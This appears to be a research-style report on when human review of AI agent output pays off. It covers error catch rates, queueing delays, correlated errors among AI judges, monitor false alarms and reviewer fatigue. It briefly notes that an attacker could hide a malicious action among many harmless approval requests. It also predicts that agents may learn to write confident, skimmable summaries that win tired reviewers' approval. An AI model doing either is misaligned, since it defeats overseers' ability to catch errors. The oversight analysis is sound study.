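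Routing fails when an agent is confidently wrong, because the error never reaches a person. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on 320 cases, of which 100 required a person. Even with software that monitored the workflow for warning signs, the systems failed to escalate 12% to 24% of those cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a method for keeping the rate of such misses near a chosen target. It worked on ordinary unsafe chatbot responses, but two versions slightly exceeded the target on responses to prompts that attackers had designed to fool automated judges.

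The saving also depends on how many cases the signal flags. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents for businesses, policies that used a confidence signal to route cases sent an average of 53% to a person. Jarmak points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would see about ten false alarms for each real problem.

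When a mistake costs little more than a review, even a doubtful case may not be worth a person's time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an uncaught mistake. At that ratio, a firm should send a post to a perfect reviewer only if the AI has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong about it.

### Automated tests

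Software teams already run automated tests on an agent's code, so a human reviewer is worth hiring only for what the tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed such tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already adopted, but even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

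Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. A firm would lose much more from broken code than from badly written code that works, so the rejection rate overstates how many costly errors the reviewers caught. The newest agent METR tested dates from 2025, and current agents may do better.

Firms can also improve their tests with very little effort. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined programs that an AI model had repaired after a change in the software they relied on. Automated tests accepted 52% of the wrong repairs that ran cleanly on a typical input. Adding one unusual input to the tests cut that to 11%. A firm deciding whether to hire a reviewer should first make improvements like this, then measure how many errors remain.

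### AI reviewers

AI already does much of the reviewing in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at code changes that agents proposed to popular projects. Of the changes with any recorded review, 59% had only other agents as reviewers.

Two benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers and people miss different things. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes that had introduced a known bug into a real project. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs and almost half of the most severe ones. The projects had accepted all of these changes, so any person who reviewed them had missed the bug. AI review can therefore catch more bugs even where people already check the code. Newer models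 have overtaken the ones in this test, so the share they find has probably risen.

AI reviewers do far worse when the relevant knowledge isn't written down. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the files that tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. They raised 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns people had raised. They did best at spotting out-of-date instructions, which a reviewer can check against the code. This suggests that people are most useful for what they know about the firm and its intentions, and that a firm could make AI review more useful by writing more of that knowledge down.

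An AI judge can also do part of the checking and leave the rest to people. Gan and colleagues trained a small model to do this while keeping its error rate below 10% on the cases it decided. It could decide 30% of cases on one set of agent tasks and 59% on another. At six minutes per human check, that saves 30 to 59 hours per 1,000 cases. But the model did this almost entirely by rejecting failed work, and could rarely certify that work was good enough to release. People would read fewer obvious failures but still have to check most of the work that might reach a client.

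Using several AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, n judges with correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) independent ones, so these ten were worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. Passing hard cases to a more expensive judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cheap and expensive judges made mistakes in the same places, and escalating from the cheap ones to the expensive ones gained little.

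Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check an agent's work can create false confidence. AI checking is cheap, so a firm can report that it verifies nearly everything even though its AI reviewer misses the errors it shares with the agent.

A firm will usually gain more from a checker built by a different developer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different model family.

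It is less clear whether this remedy will last. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking other families' work. Both findings can be true if a stronger reviewer catches more errors overall, but the few it misses are increasingly the ones every model misses. Those errors would be the most worth a person's time because no AI reviewer would flag them.

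### Random samples

Auditing a random sample does more to measure the error rate than to prevent errors, but it is the only one of these alternatives that can reveal errors every automated check has missed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an AI judge's error rate can depend on the work it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may be wrong for the next. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample instead of relying on the judge's past record. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such audits in simulations with deliberately bad AI judges, including some that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The error estimates remained valid with people auditing 5% to 15% of cases. Better judges reduced the number of audits needed but weren't required for valid estimates.

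The sample should cover each kind of work, because an average can hide a serious weakness. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The software agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditing method that learned where the errors were concentrated needed fewer checks to show that the software fell short. A firm with similar results could stop reviewing the best categories and spend those hours on the worst.

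## What does waiting for a human cost?

A partner may need two hours to read a client report but take two days to return it because other work comes first. The review cost includes only the two hours, while the delay cost depends on the full two days.

Software teams keep the best records of how long people spend reviewing and how long others wait for them. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write research software, 84% of respondents spent no more than five hours a week reviewing code, yet many authors waited four to seven days for a first response. Some of the waiting happens after the reviewer has finished, so faster reading would not shorten it. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites earlier research in which 29% to 63% of a review's lifetime passed between the reviewer accepting a change and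 the team merging it into the shared code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper for the pure-cost view, says developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours reviewing code, and calls the delay "an increasingly unacceptable tax". But how much delay review causes depends on how busy the reviewers are and on what has to wait for them, and a firm can change both.

### A ceiling on speed

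Suppose a task takes a person ten hours. With an agent, somebody spends 30 minutes specifying the task, the finished work waits an hour for a reviewer, and checking it takes another 30 minutes. The gain in speed is

speed-up = unaided time / (specifying + waiting + checking + the agent's own time)

If the agent needs two hours, the task takes four hours instead of ten, a speed-up of 2.5. An agent ten times faster raises the speed-up to 4.5. An agent that finished instantly would raise it only to 10 / 2 = 5, because the other two hours remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a similar limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. Near the limit, a firm gains more from shortening the wait than from buying a faster agent. Cutting the wait to 30 minutes would raise the limit to 6.7.

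If the reviewer takes two working days to start, the ceiling on the speedup falls below one, and a person would have finished the task sooner by hand. This comparison assumes that nobody reviews the person's work. Where colleagues check each other's work anyway, the unaided time includes the same two-day wait, and the ceiling is about 1.6.

The ceiling applies to a single task from start to finish. A person can start other tasks while one waits, so the hour they spend specifying and checking each task limits their monthly output, rather than the waiting. That limit is at most ten times their unaided output.

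### How a queue forms

The hour of waiting in this example is not a constant, because it depends on how much other work the reviewer has. Take a reviewer who can clear ten reports an hour. If reports arrive at random and the time each one needs varies widely around six minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time a report spends in review, counting both the wait and the check:

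hours in review = 1 / (reports the reviewer can clear per hour − reports arriving per hour)

If a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour and eight arrive, the average time to a decision is half an hour. At 9.5 arrivals an hour it rises to two hours, because the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and has almost no spare time to clear a backlog. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit.

In the earlier worked example, with its 5% error rate and $20 review, delay cost $5 per report, or a half-hour wait at $10 an hour. The table keeps everything else the same but increases the agent's output.

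| Reports arriving per hour | Average time in review | Delay cost per report | Net value of review per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 min | $2 | +$44 |
| 8 | 30 min | $5 | +$41 |
| 9 | 1 hour | $10 | +$36 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | $20 | +$26 |
| 9.8 | 5 hours | $50 | −$4 |

Between the last two rows, the agent produces 3% more reports and review goes from worthwhile to a net loss. The agent makes no more errors, and the reviewer misses no more of them. A firm that adds agents but keeps its old review rule can turn review from a source of reliability into a pure cost without noticing.

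The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and waits would be shorter if reports arrived at steady intervals or longer if they arrived in batches. The figures are also long-run averages, which a queue this close to its limit may take months to reach.

At 9.5 reports an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time from two hours to about eight minutes. Each reviewer would be idle slightly more than half the time. This idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager might mistake it for waste.

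The rule that a firm should review everything or nothing also fails when reports queue, because each report sent for review makes the others wait longer. At 9.8 reports an hour, reviewing all of them loses the firm about $44 an hour compared with reviewing none. If it picked 8.5 an hour at random and released the rest unread, it would gain about $330 an hour.

### After coding agents arrived

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of such a queue. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer, and the company came close in April 2026. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and the added changes were larger.

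Under the simple model, any reviewer who had been busy more than half the time would have faced an endless backlog if the company had kept reviewing in the same way. Waits did grow for a while. Before the mandate, the slowest tenth of changes with substantive human review took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours, then fell to about 73 in 2026.

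The queue stayed finite largely because people reviewed a smaller share of the work. Substantive human review fell from about 48% of merged changes to about 21%. Output per developer roughly doubled, so people now substantively reviewed about 42 changes for every 48 they had before. The company's capacity for careful review seems to have been nearly fixed. Automated review covered much of the rest, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

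The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, as the pure-cost view would predict, though neither rate includes errors that nobody has noticed yet. The rise from 63 to 73 hours is also not all waiting, because the measured time includes some of the author's writing, and developers may have saved careful review for harder changes.

Waiting times in public projects are even easier to misread. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent-written changes were merged within six minutes of being opened, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects closed changes from OpenAI's Codex agent about ten times faster than human ones, and questioned how deeply anyone had reviewed the Codex changes. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review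 in an AI World* (2026), agents' changes are reviewed less often than people's, though the gap is narrowing. A team's average wait can therefore fall after it adopts agents because fewer of its changes wait for a reviewer.

To measure how much delay human review adds, a firm should time only the work that people review, starting when it is ready for review. Ordinary records often don't show when that was. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which examines a financial technology startup, warns that developers may open a change before they finish it, so the time to first approval can include time spent finishing the change.

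### Anthropic's idle agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published of its own staff on 16 October 2026, concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person's input.

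If people had answered instantly, those sessions would have taken a fifth of the time. But the 80% spent waiting doesn't measure the cost of review. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, describes the agents as waiting for instructions, confirmation or a next step, so the 80% includes time when an employee was deciding what to ask for. It may also include time when nobody was at the desk, such as when a session was left open over lunch. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the study left out waits of more than 30 minutes when it estimated that agents worked six hours for every employee hour, but the 80% figure may not leave them out.

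Agents can also sit idle while the people supervising them are fully occupied. Suppose an employee gives each of five agents 12 minutes of attention an hour, and each agent then works alone for 12 minutes. Every agent is idle 80% of the time, and the employee never stops. Firms mostly pay for AI by the amount of text it processes, so an idle agent costs little, and it makes sense for the agent to wait for the more expensive person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Despite the waiting, output measured in code commits per engineer rose about fivefold in six months, though the study cautions that more code is not necessarily better code.

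The study also found that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", meaning work on managing the agents, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), this includes specifications for jobs that use several agents, agents that review other agents, and monitors for automated work. Much of that is an attempt to avoid checking by hand. The figures also count sessions, not hours, so they cannot show how much of the working week employees spend on review.

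Hochstein estimates that reading a week of agent output at 250 words a minute would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing else would read less than a tenth of that output. Some of the text may be intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but a rule that people read everything would be impossible to follow in engineering and research.

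One Anthropic engineer complained that agents raise trivial and serious requests with the same urgency, like children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Reviewing urgent requests first would reduce the harm caused by waiting without adding review time.

### What an hour of delay costs

For some work, waiting for a human has no downside. If an agent finishes a report at 2 a.m., a partner reads it at 9 a.m. and the client expects it at noon, the seven-hour wait does not delay delivery.

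Waiting for approval causes much longer delays when each step depends on the one before. Suppose an agent needs a minute for each of 20 steps and a person must approve every step before the next can start. If each approval takes half an hour, 20 minutes of work takes more than ten hours. A single approval at the end would add only half an hour but let early errors spread, so a sensible compromise is to stop the agent once or twice, just before steps that many others depend on.

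In fast trading, delay can wipe out the entire value of a trade. If a price gap lasts two seconds and approval takes 30, the delay blocks good and bad trades alike, even with a perfect reviewer. People can still set limits in advance on what the agent may buy, and stop it when its losses pass some level.

Cyber defence is similar, except that the loss keeps growing. If an intruder is copying customer files and an agent must wait ten minutes for permission to disconnect the infected laptop, the intruder can keep copying files for those ten minutes.

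### Approve first or check afterwards

A firm can avoid most of these delays by letting the agent act and reviewing the action later. Whether that is safe depends on how much of the damage a reviewer can still undo. Let v be the share of the loss that review can still prevent once an error has taken effect. If repairs cost the same either way, and false rejections do too, approval in advance is better when

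q·s·(1 − v)·L > d

The left side is the average loss from catching errors late, which is $70 × (1 − v) in the worked example. With a delay cost of $5, the firm should require advance approval unless later review could prevent more than 93% of the loss. With the overloaded reviewer in the last row of the queue table, the delay cost is $50 and advance approval loses money, but later review would still pay for itself if it could prevent more than about 35% of the loss.

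A backlog still matters when review comes afterwards, because errors do more damage the longer they go unnoticed, which lowers v. But the 95% of reports that are correct no longer lose value while they wait for review.

Two actions can both look urgent but call for opposite rules, because they differ in what can be undone. Disconnecting a laptop is easy to undo but file theft isn't, so the agent should disconnect it first and let a person check afterwards. A person should approve a payment before it goes out, because a three-hour delay usually does little harm, while money sent to a fraudster may never come back.

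Requiring approval for every action ignores this difference. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's argument that such a rule creates friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer approvals, but its argument holds for actions that are easy to reverse, because the delay outweighs the harm that review would prevent.

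When a firm does want approval before an agent acts, it has to make sure the review can block the action. Jarmak distinguishes a gate, which stops the action until somebody approves it, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead anyway. A firm that mistakes an advisory review for a gate pays for a reviewer but gets no protection from errors it cannot undo.

Some irreversible actions are easy to make reversible. If an agent moves files to a folder that deletes them after 30 days, instead of deleting them immediately, a reviewer has a month to find any mistake, and the agent doesn't have to wait.

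## Do human reviewers catch errors, or spoil correct work?

The worked example assumed that a reviewer finds 70% of an agent's errors and spoils 2% of its correct reports. Few studies have measured these rates for people who check agents. Much of the evidence comes from studies of radiologists, judges and recruiters who used older, simpler software. This evidence is a better guide to how reviewers behave than to how much a current agent needs them.

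### People checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web, runs code and shows its user a log of steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants had an agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Although participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of 12 for the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another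 saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it.

The second study tested three ways to summarise what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted | Average time |
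|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 6.5 min |
| Text with links | 52% | 17% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 0% | 8.7 min |

Each summary was used with different tasks, and each figure in the third column is based on 12 judgements, so these gaps may be partly due to chance or to the tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows little besides the process.

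In the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full log and compared this new interface with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. Participants who missed an error were more confident in the wrong answer with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The uncertainty around all of these effects is wide because the study had so few participants.

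The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old interface and the same number with the new one, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from false rejections, which fell from two to none.

A catch rate of 54% (13 in 24) would raise the break-even error rate in the worked example from 2.0% to about 2.5%, so a mediocre reviewer can still be worth paying. But these participants knew that their job was to judge the answers, and half the answers were wrong, so they had more reason to be suspicious than everyday reviewers do.

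### Why errors get past reviewers

Accepting an answer because the steps look sensible is a form of automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related tendency called anchoring: people who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Someone who reviews finished work nearly always sees the answer first. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, but it also lowers false rejections. A reviewer who approves everything has an s and an f of zero, so the only cost of the review is the reviewer's wage.

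Good agents create another problem because their errors are rare, and people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms as a single set. The hospital's radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work, where cancer is rare, than the six missed when half the cases had it.

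Some of this is sensible, since a reviewer who expects fewer errors should stop looking sooner. But early stopping does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make people take longer. A forced delay before answering did not remove the effect, and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not yet looked at did not even make their search more thorough.

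So the catch rate probably falls as agents improve, but the formula leaves this out because it holds s fixed. For an agent that errs in 1% of reports, at $20,000 per escaped error, review was worth $113 per report with a catch rate of 70%. If the catch rate fell to 50% because errors were rare, review would be worth $74. The drop may be smaller for reading reports than for scanning images, because a reader who looks up every citation has just as many to check when errors are rare.

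When an agent keeps asking for permission, approval fatigue lets more bad actions through, though Mitchell and colleagues give no figure for how many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests mount up. In the model, safety first rises as a larger share of actions is sent to the reviewer, then falls.

Suppose, for example, that 5% of requests contain an error, and that the reviewer's catch rate falls steadily from 80% on a day with almost no requests to zero on a day with 200. With 50 requests a day, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, or 1.5 a day. With 100 requests, the reviewer catches 40%, or 2.0 a day, and with 150, only 20%, or 1.5 a day. Past 100, each extra request reduces the total number of errors caught, and an attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. The curve in *Oversight Has a Capacity* is also calculated,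 and its shape for real reviewers has yet to be measured.

In the same paper, reviewers labelled 125 deliberately awkward agent actions as risky or not. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent misses are therefore disagreements about what counts as an error.

### Do agents wear down the people who check them?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that extended use of agents erodes the skills that review depends on. This is more worrying than attention fading over an afternoon, which a break can restore. People who delegate a task stop practising it, so they become worse at recognising when it is done badly. Meanwhile, the agent handles the routine cases and leaves people the rare and difficult ones, which require the most skill. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

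Mitchell and colleagues offer limited evidence that supervising agents makes people worse at catching errors. They cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but the experiment did not test reviewing, and weaker connectivity may only mean that the task took less effort. They also cite software developers who say they feel distant from the code they must review. These accounts are believable, but people are poor judges of their own skill. The paper describes no study that tracked how many errors people caught over months of supervising agents.

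An article on eroding skills in *Communications of the ACM* cites a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of endoscopists who routinely used AI. In examinations done without AI, they found precancerous growths less often after they had grown used to it than before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

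One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. They add that adaptation could make review worse. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but so far only a prediction.

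Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", but the decline they describe comes mostly from a lack of practice. A partner who still writes some reports unaided would lose less skill than one who only reads the agent's. That practice takes time, which a firm should include in the cost of review. If a firm skips it, the catch rate measured in the first month may overstate the share of errors its reviewers catch in the third year.

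### When a reviewer's changes help

Reviewers also change things that were right. Leaving aside the reviewer's time and the delay, the changes help if the errors they fix are worth more than the correct work they spoil:

q·s·(L − k) > (1 − q)·f·w

If every mistake costs the same, so that L − k equals w, this becomes

s / f > (1 − q) / q

To reduce mistakes when an agent has a 5% error rate, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. At a 1% error rate, the ratio must exceed 99. The reviewer in the worked example has a ratio of 35 (70% divided by 2%), and so reduces mistakes at the 5% error rate but adds them at 1%.

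Equivalently, the share of reviewers' changes that fix a real error must exceed w / (w + L − k). If spoiling a correct report costs as much as catching an error saves, more than half the changes must be right. In the worked example, where a spoiled report costs $50 and a caught error saves $1,900, only 2.6% must be.

Experiments usually measure accuracy, so they hold reviewers to the stricter standard, which treats all errors as equally bad. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's. Where the person alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person, but where the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 standard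 deviations worse than the AI.

One of these experiments used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. People classifying bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% when they saw the AI's answers, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's answers. For every 100 reviews, they introduced four more errors than they corrected.

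Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference across the experiments, but the type of task did. Combinations of people and AI showed a loss when people chose between fixed options and a small gain (0.19) when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could be due to chance. Much of what agents do is create things, but only 34 results covered tasks of that kind. The AI in these experiments is also old, and people added almost nothing to the newer models in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

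In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why people add so little. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose, sometimes with predictions from a 2019 AI system and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. Judged against a panel of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's.

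The researchers traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes both the AI and the radiologist suspect a disease, a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. An ideal combination of the two opinions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Because the radiologists fell short of that ideal, the best arrangement gave most cases to either a radiologist working alone or the AI working alone.

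*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. This is compatible with automation bias because the two can affect different people. The participants who checked the aquarium price had no opinion of their own to compare with the agent's, while a radiologist has years of training and their own opinion of every X-ray. If this difference explains the results, novices will tend to miss errors and experts will tend to spoil correct work.

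Experts may also overrule a tool less often as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is correct. Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and it is unlikely that both were right.

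### Managers and judges who overruled a score

Two studies of older scoring systems measured the consequences of overrides. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore it. The test lengthened new employees' average stay by about 25%, which mattered because the median employee left after 99 days. Managers made about 22% of the possible exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, and the researchers found no sign that these employees were more productive while they stayed.

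This comparison is between managers, so it does not show that the average exception was a mistake. The records also omit job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined offers would look like one who had ignored the test, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested again, and judges could overrule its recommendation. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they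 had chosen which cases to overrule at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants, so a firm tracking override rates, as IMDA advises, could not have told the two groups apart. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

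Both scoring systems used far less information than an agent that can read a whole file, so a reviewer today may have less to add. But the systems made predictions that a reviewer could not check in advance, such as whether a defendant would return to court, whereas a partner at a consulting firm can look up whether a cited book exists. False rejections should be rare when the reviewer can check the answer, and common when the reviewer is substituting one opinion for another. A consulting firm therefore has more to gain from a partner who verifies citations than from one who rewrites forecasts.

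### When careless checking is rational

A reviewer may be able to catch an error and still have no reason to try. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who decides how much work to give to an AI and how hard to check it. An employee who finds an error redoes the task by hand. In this model, checking is worth the employee's effort if

q·s·(B·p − c) > v

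where B is what success instead of failure is worth to the employee, p is the chance that redoing the task succeeds, c is the effort of redoing it and v is the effort of checking. This is the firm's own calculation with the employee's stakes in place of the firm's.

In the paper's numerical example, nobody is biased or misinformed about the AI. The employee succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. Success is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the firm. If the employee is bad at spotting errors and doing a task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the employee does better by handing everything to the AI unchecked. The employee loses 1.4 units from extra failures but saves 2.5 in effort. The firm loses 2.6 units and values the saved effort at only 0.75.

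The model also produces sudden jumps in delegation. The employee's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all, as with Deming's circuits. Under the paper's formulas, a quicker employee, for whom manual work takes 1 unit of effort, does everything by hand if their checking skill is just below a certain threshold. Just above it, the employee delegates everything and catches about 35% of the AI's errors. Two colleagues of almost equal ability can therefore work in opposite ways, and a slightly better AI can move an employee from fully manual work to full delegation. A firm whose catch rate collapses after an AI upgrade should examine how it rewards reviewers before blaming inattention.

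Authority is one such reward. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) considers a firm that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices may suit the firm better, but a person whose opinion won't affect the decision has little reason to study the case. A firm that needs the person's effort may therefore leave them the decision, and may even prefer a less reliable AI.

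In Lijo's search model, the best check for an agent with a 10% error rate lasted about 12 minutes and caught 92% of errors. If the firm acted on only half of the reviewer's corrections, and the reviewer cared only about corrections that took effect, the best check would last about 9 minutes and catch 83%.

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* discusses *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which recruiters who worked with a better AI judged applications less accurately than those who worked with a worse one, apparently because they made less effort. Deliberately choosing a worse agent would still be a poor way to keep reviewers attentive. Reviewers with the final say can also spoil correct work.

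### What raises the catch rate

Reviewers do better with evidence they can check than with reasons to believe the agent. In the agent studies, the specification listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not live in Washington State, and participants used these assumptions to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. But the final interface put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's log, even when the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A firm should show a tick only after a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account.

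To counter anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. A partner can't do this for a whole report, but could first estimate its two or three most important figures. Reviewers may resent the extra work, since there is some evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

Fewer requests also help. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, and software can handle the checks that need no judgement. In the fatigue example, cutting requests from 150 to 100 a day raised the number of errors caught from 1.5 to 2.0, even if the firm dropped requests at random, and dropping the safest ones would raise it further.

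Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues tested the principle on 102 students who searched 250 images for a letter that appeared in one image in ten. The students found a larger share of the real targets when the researchers added 50 images with known targets and showed them afterwards where each of those targets was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common.

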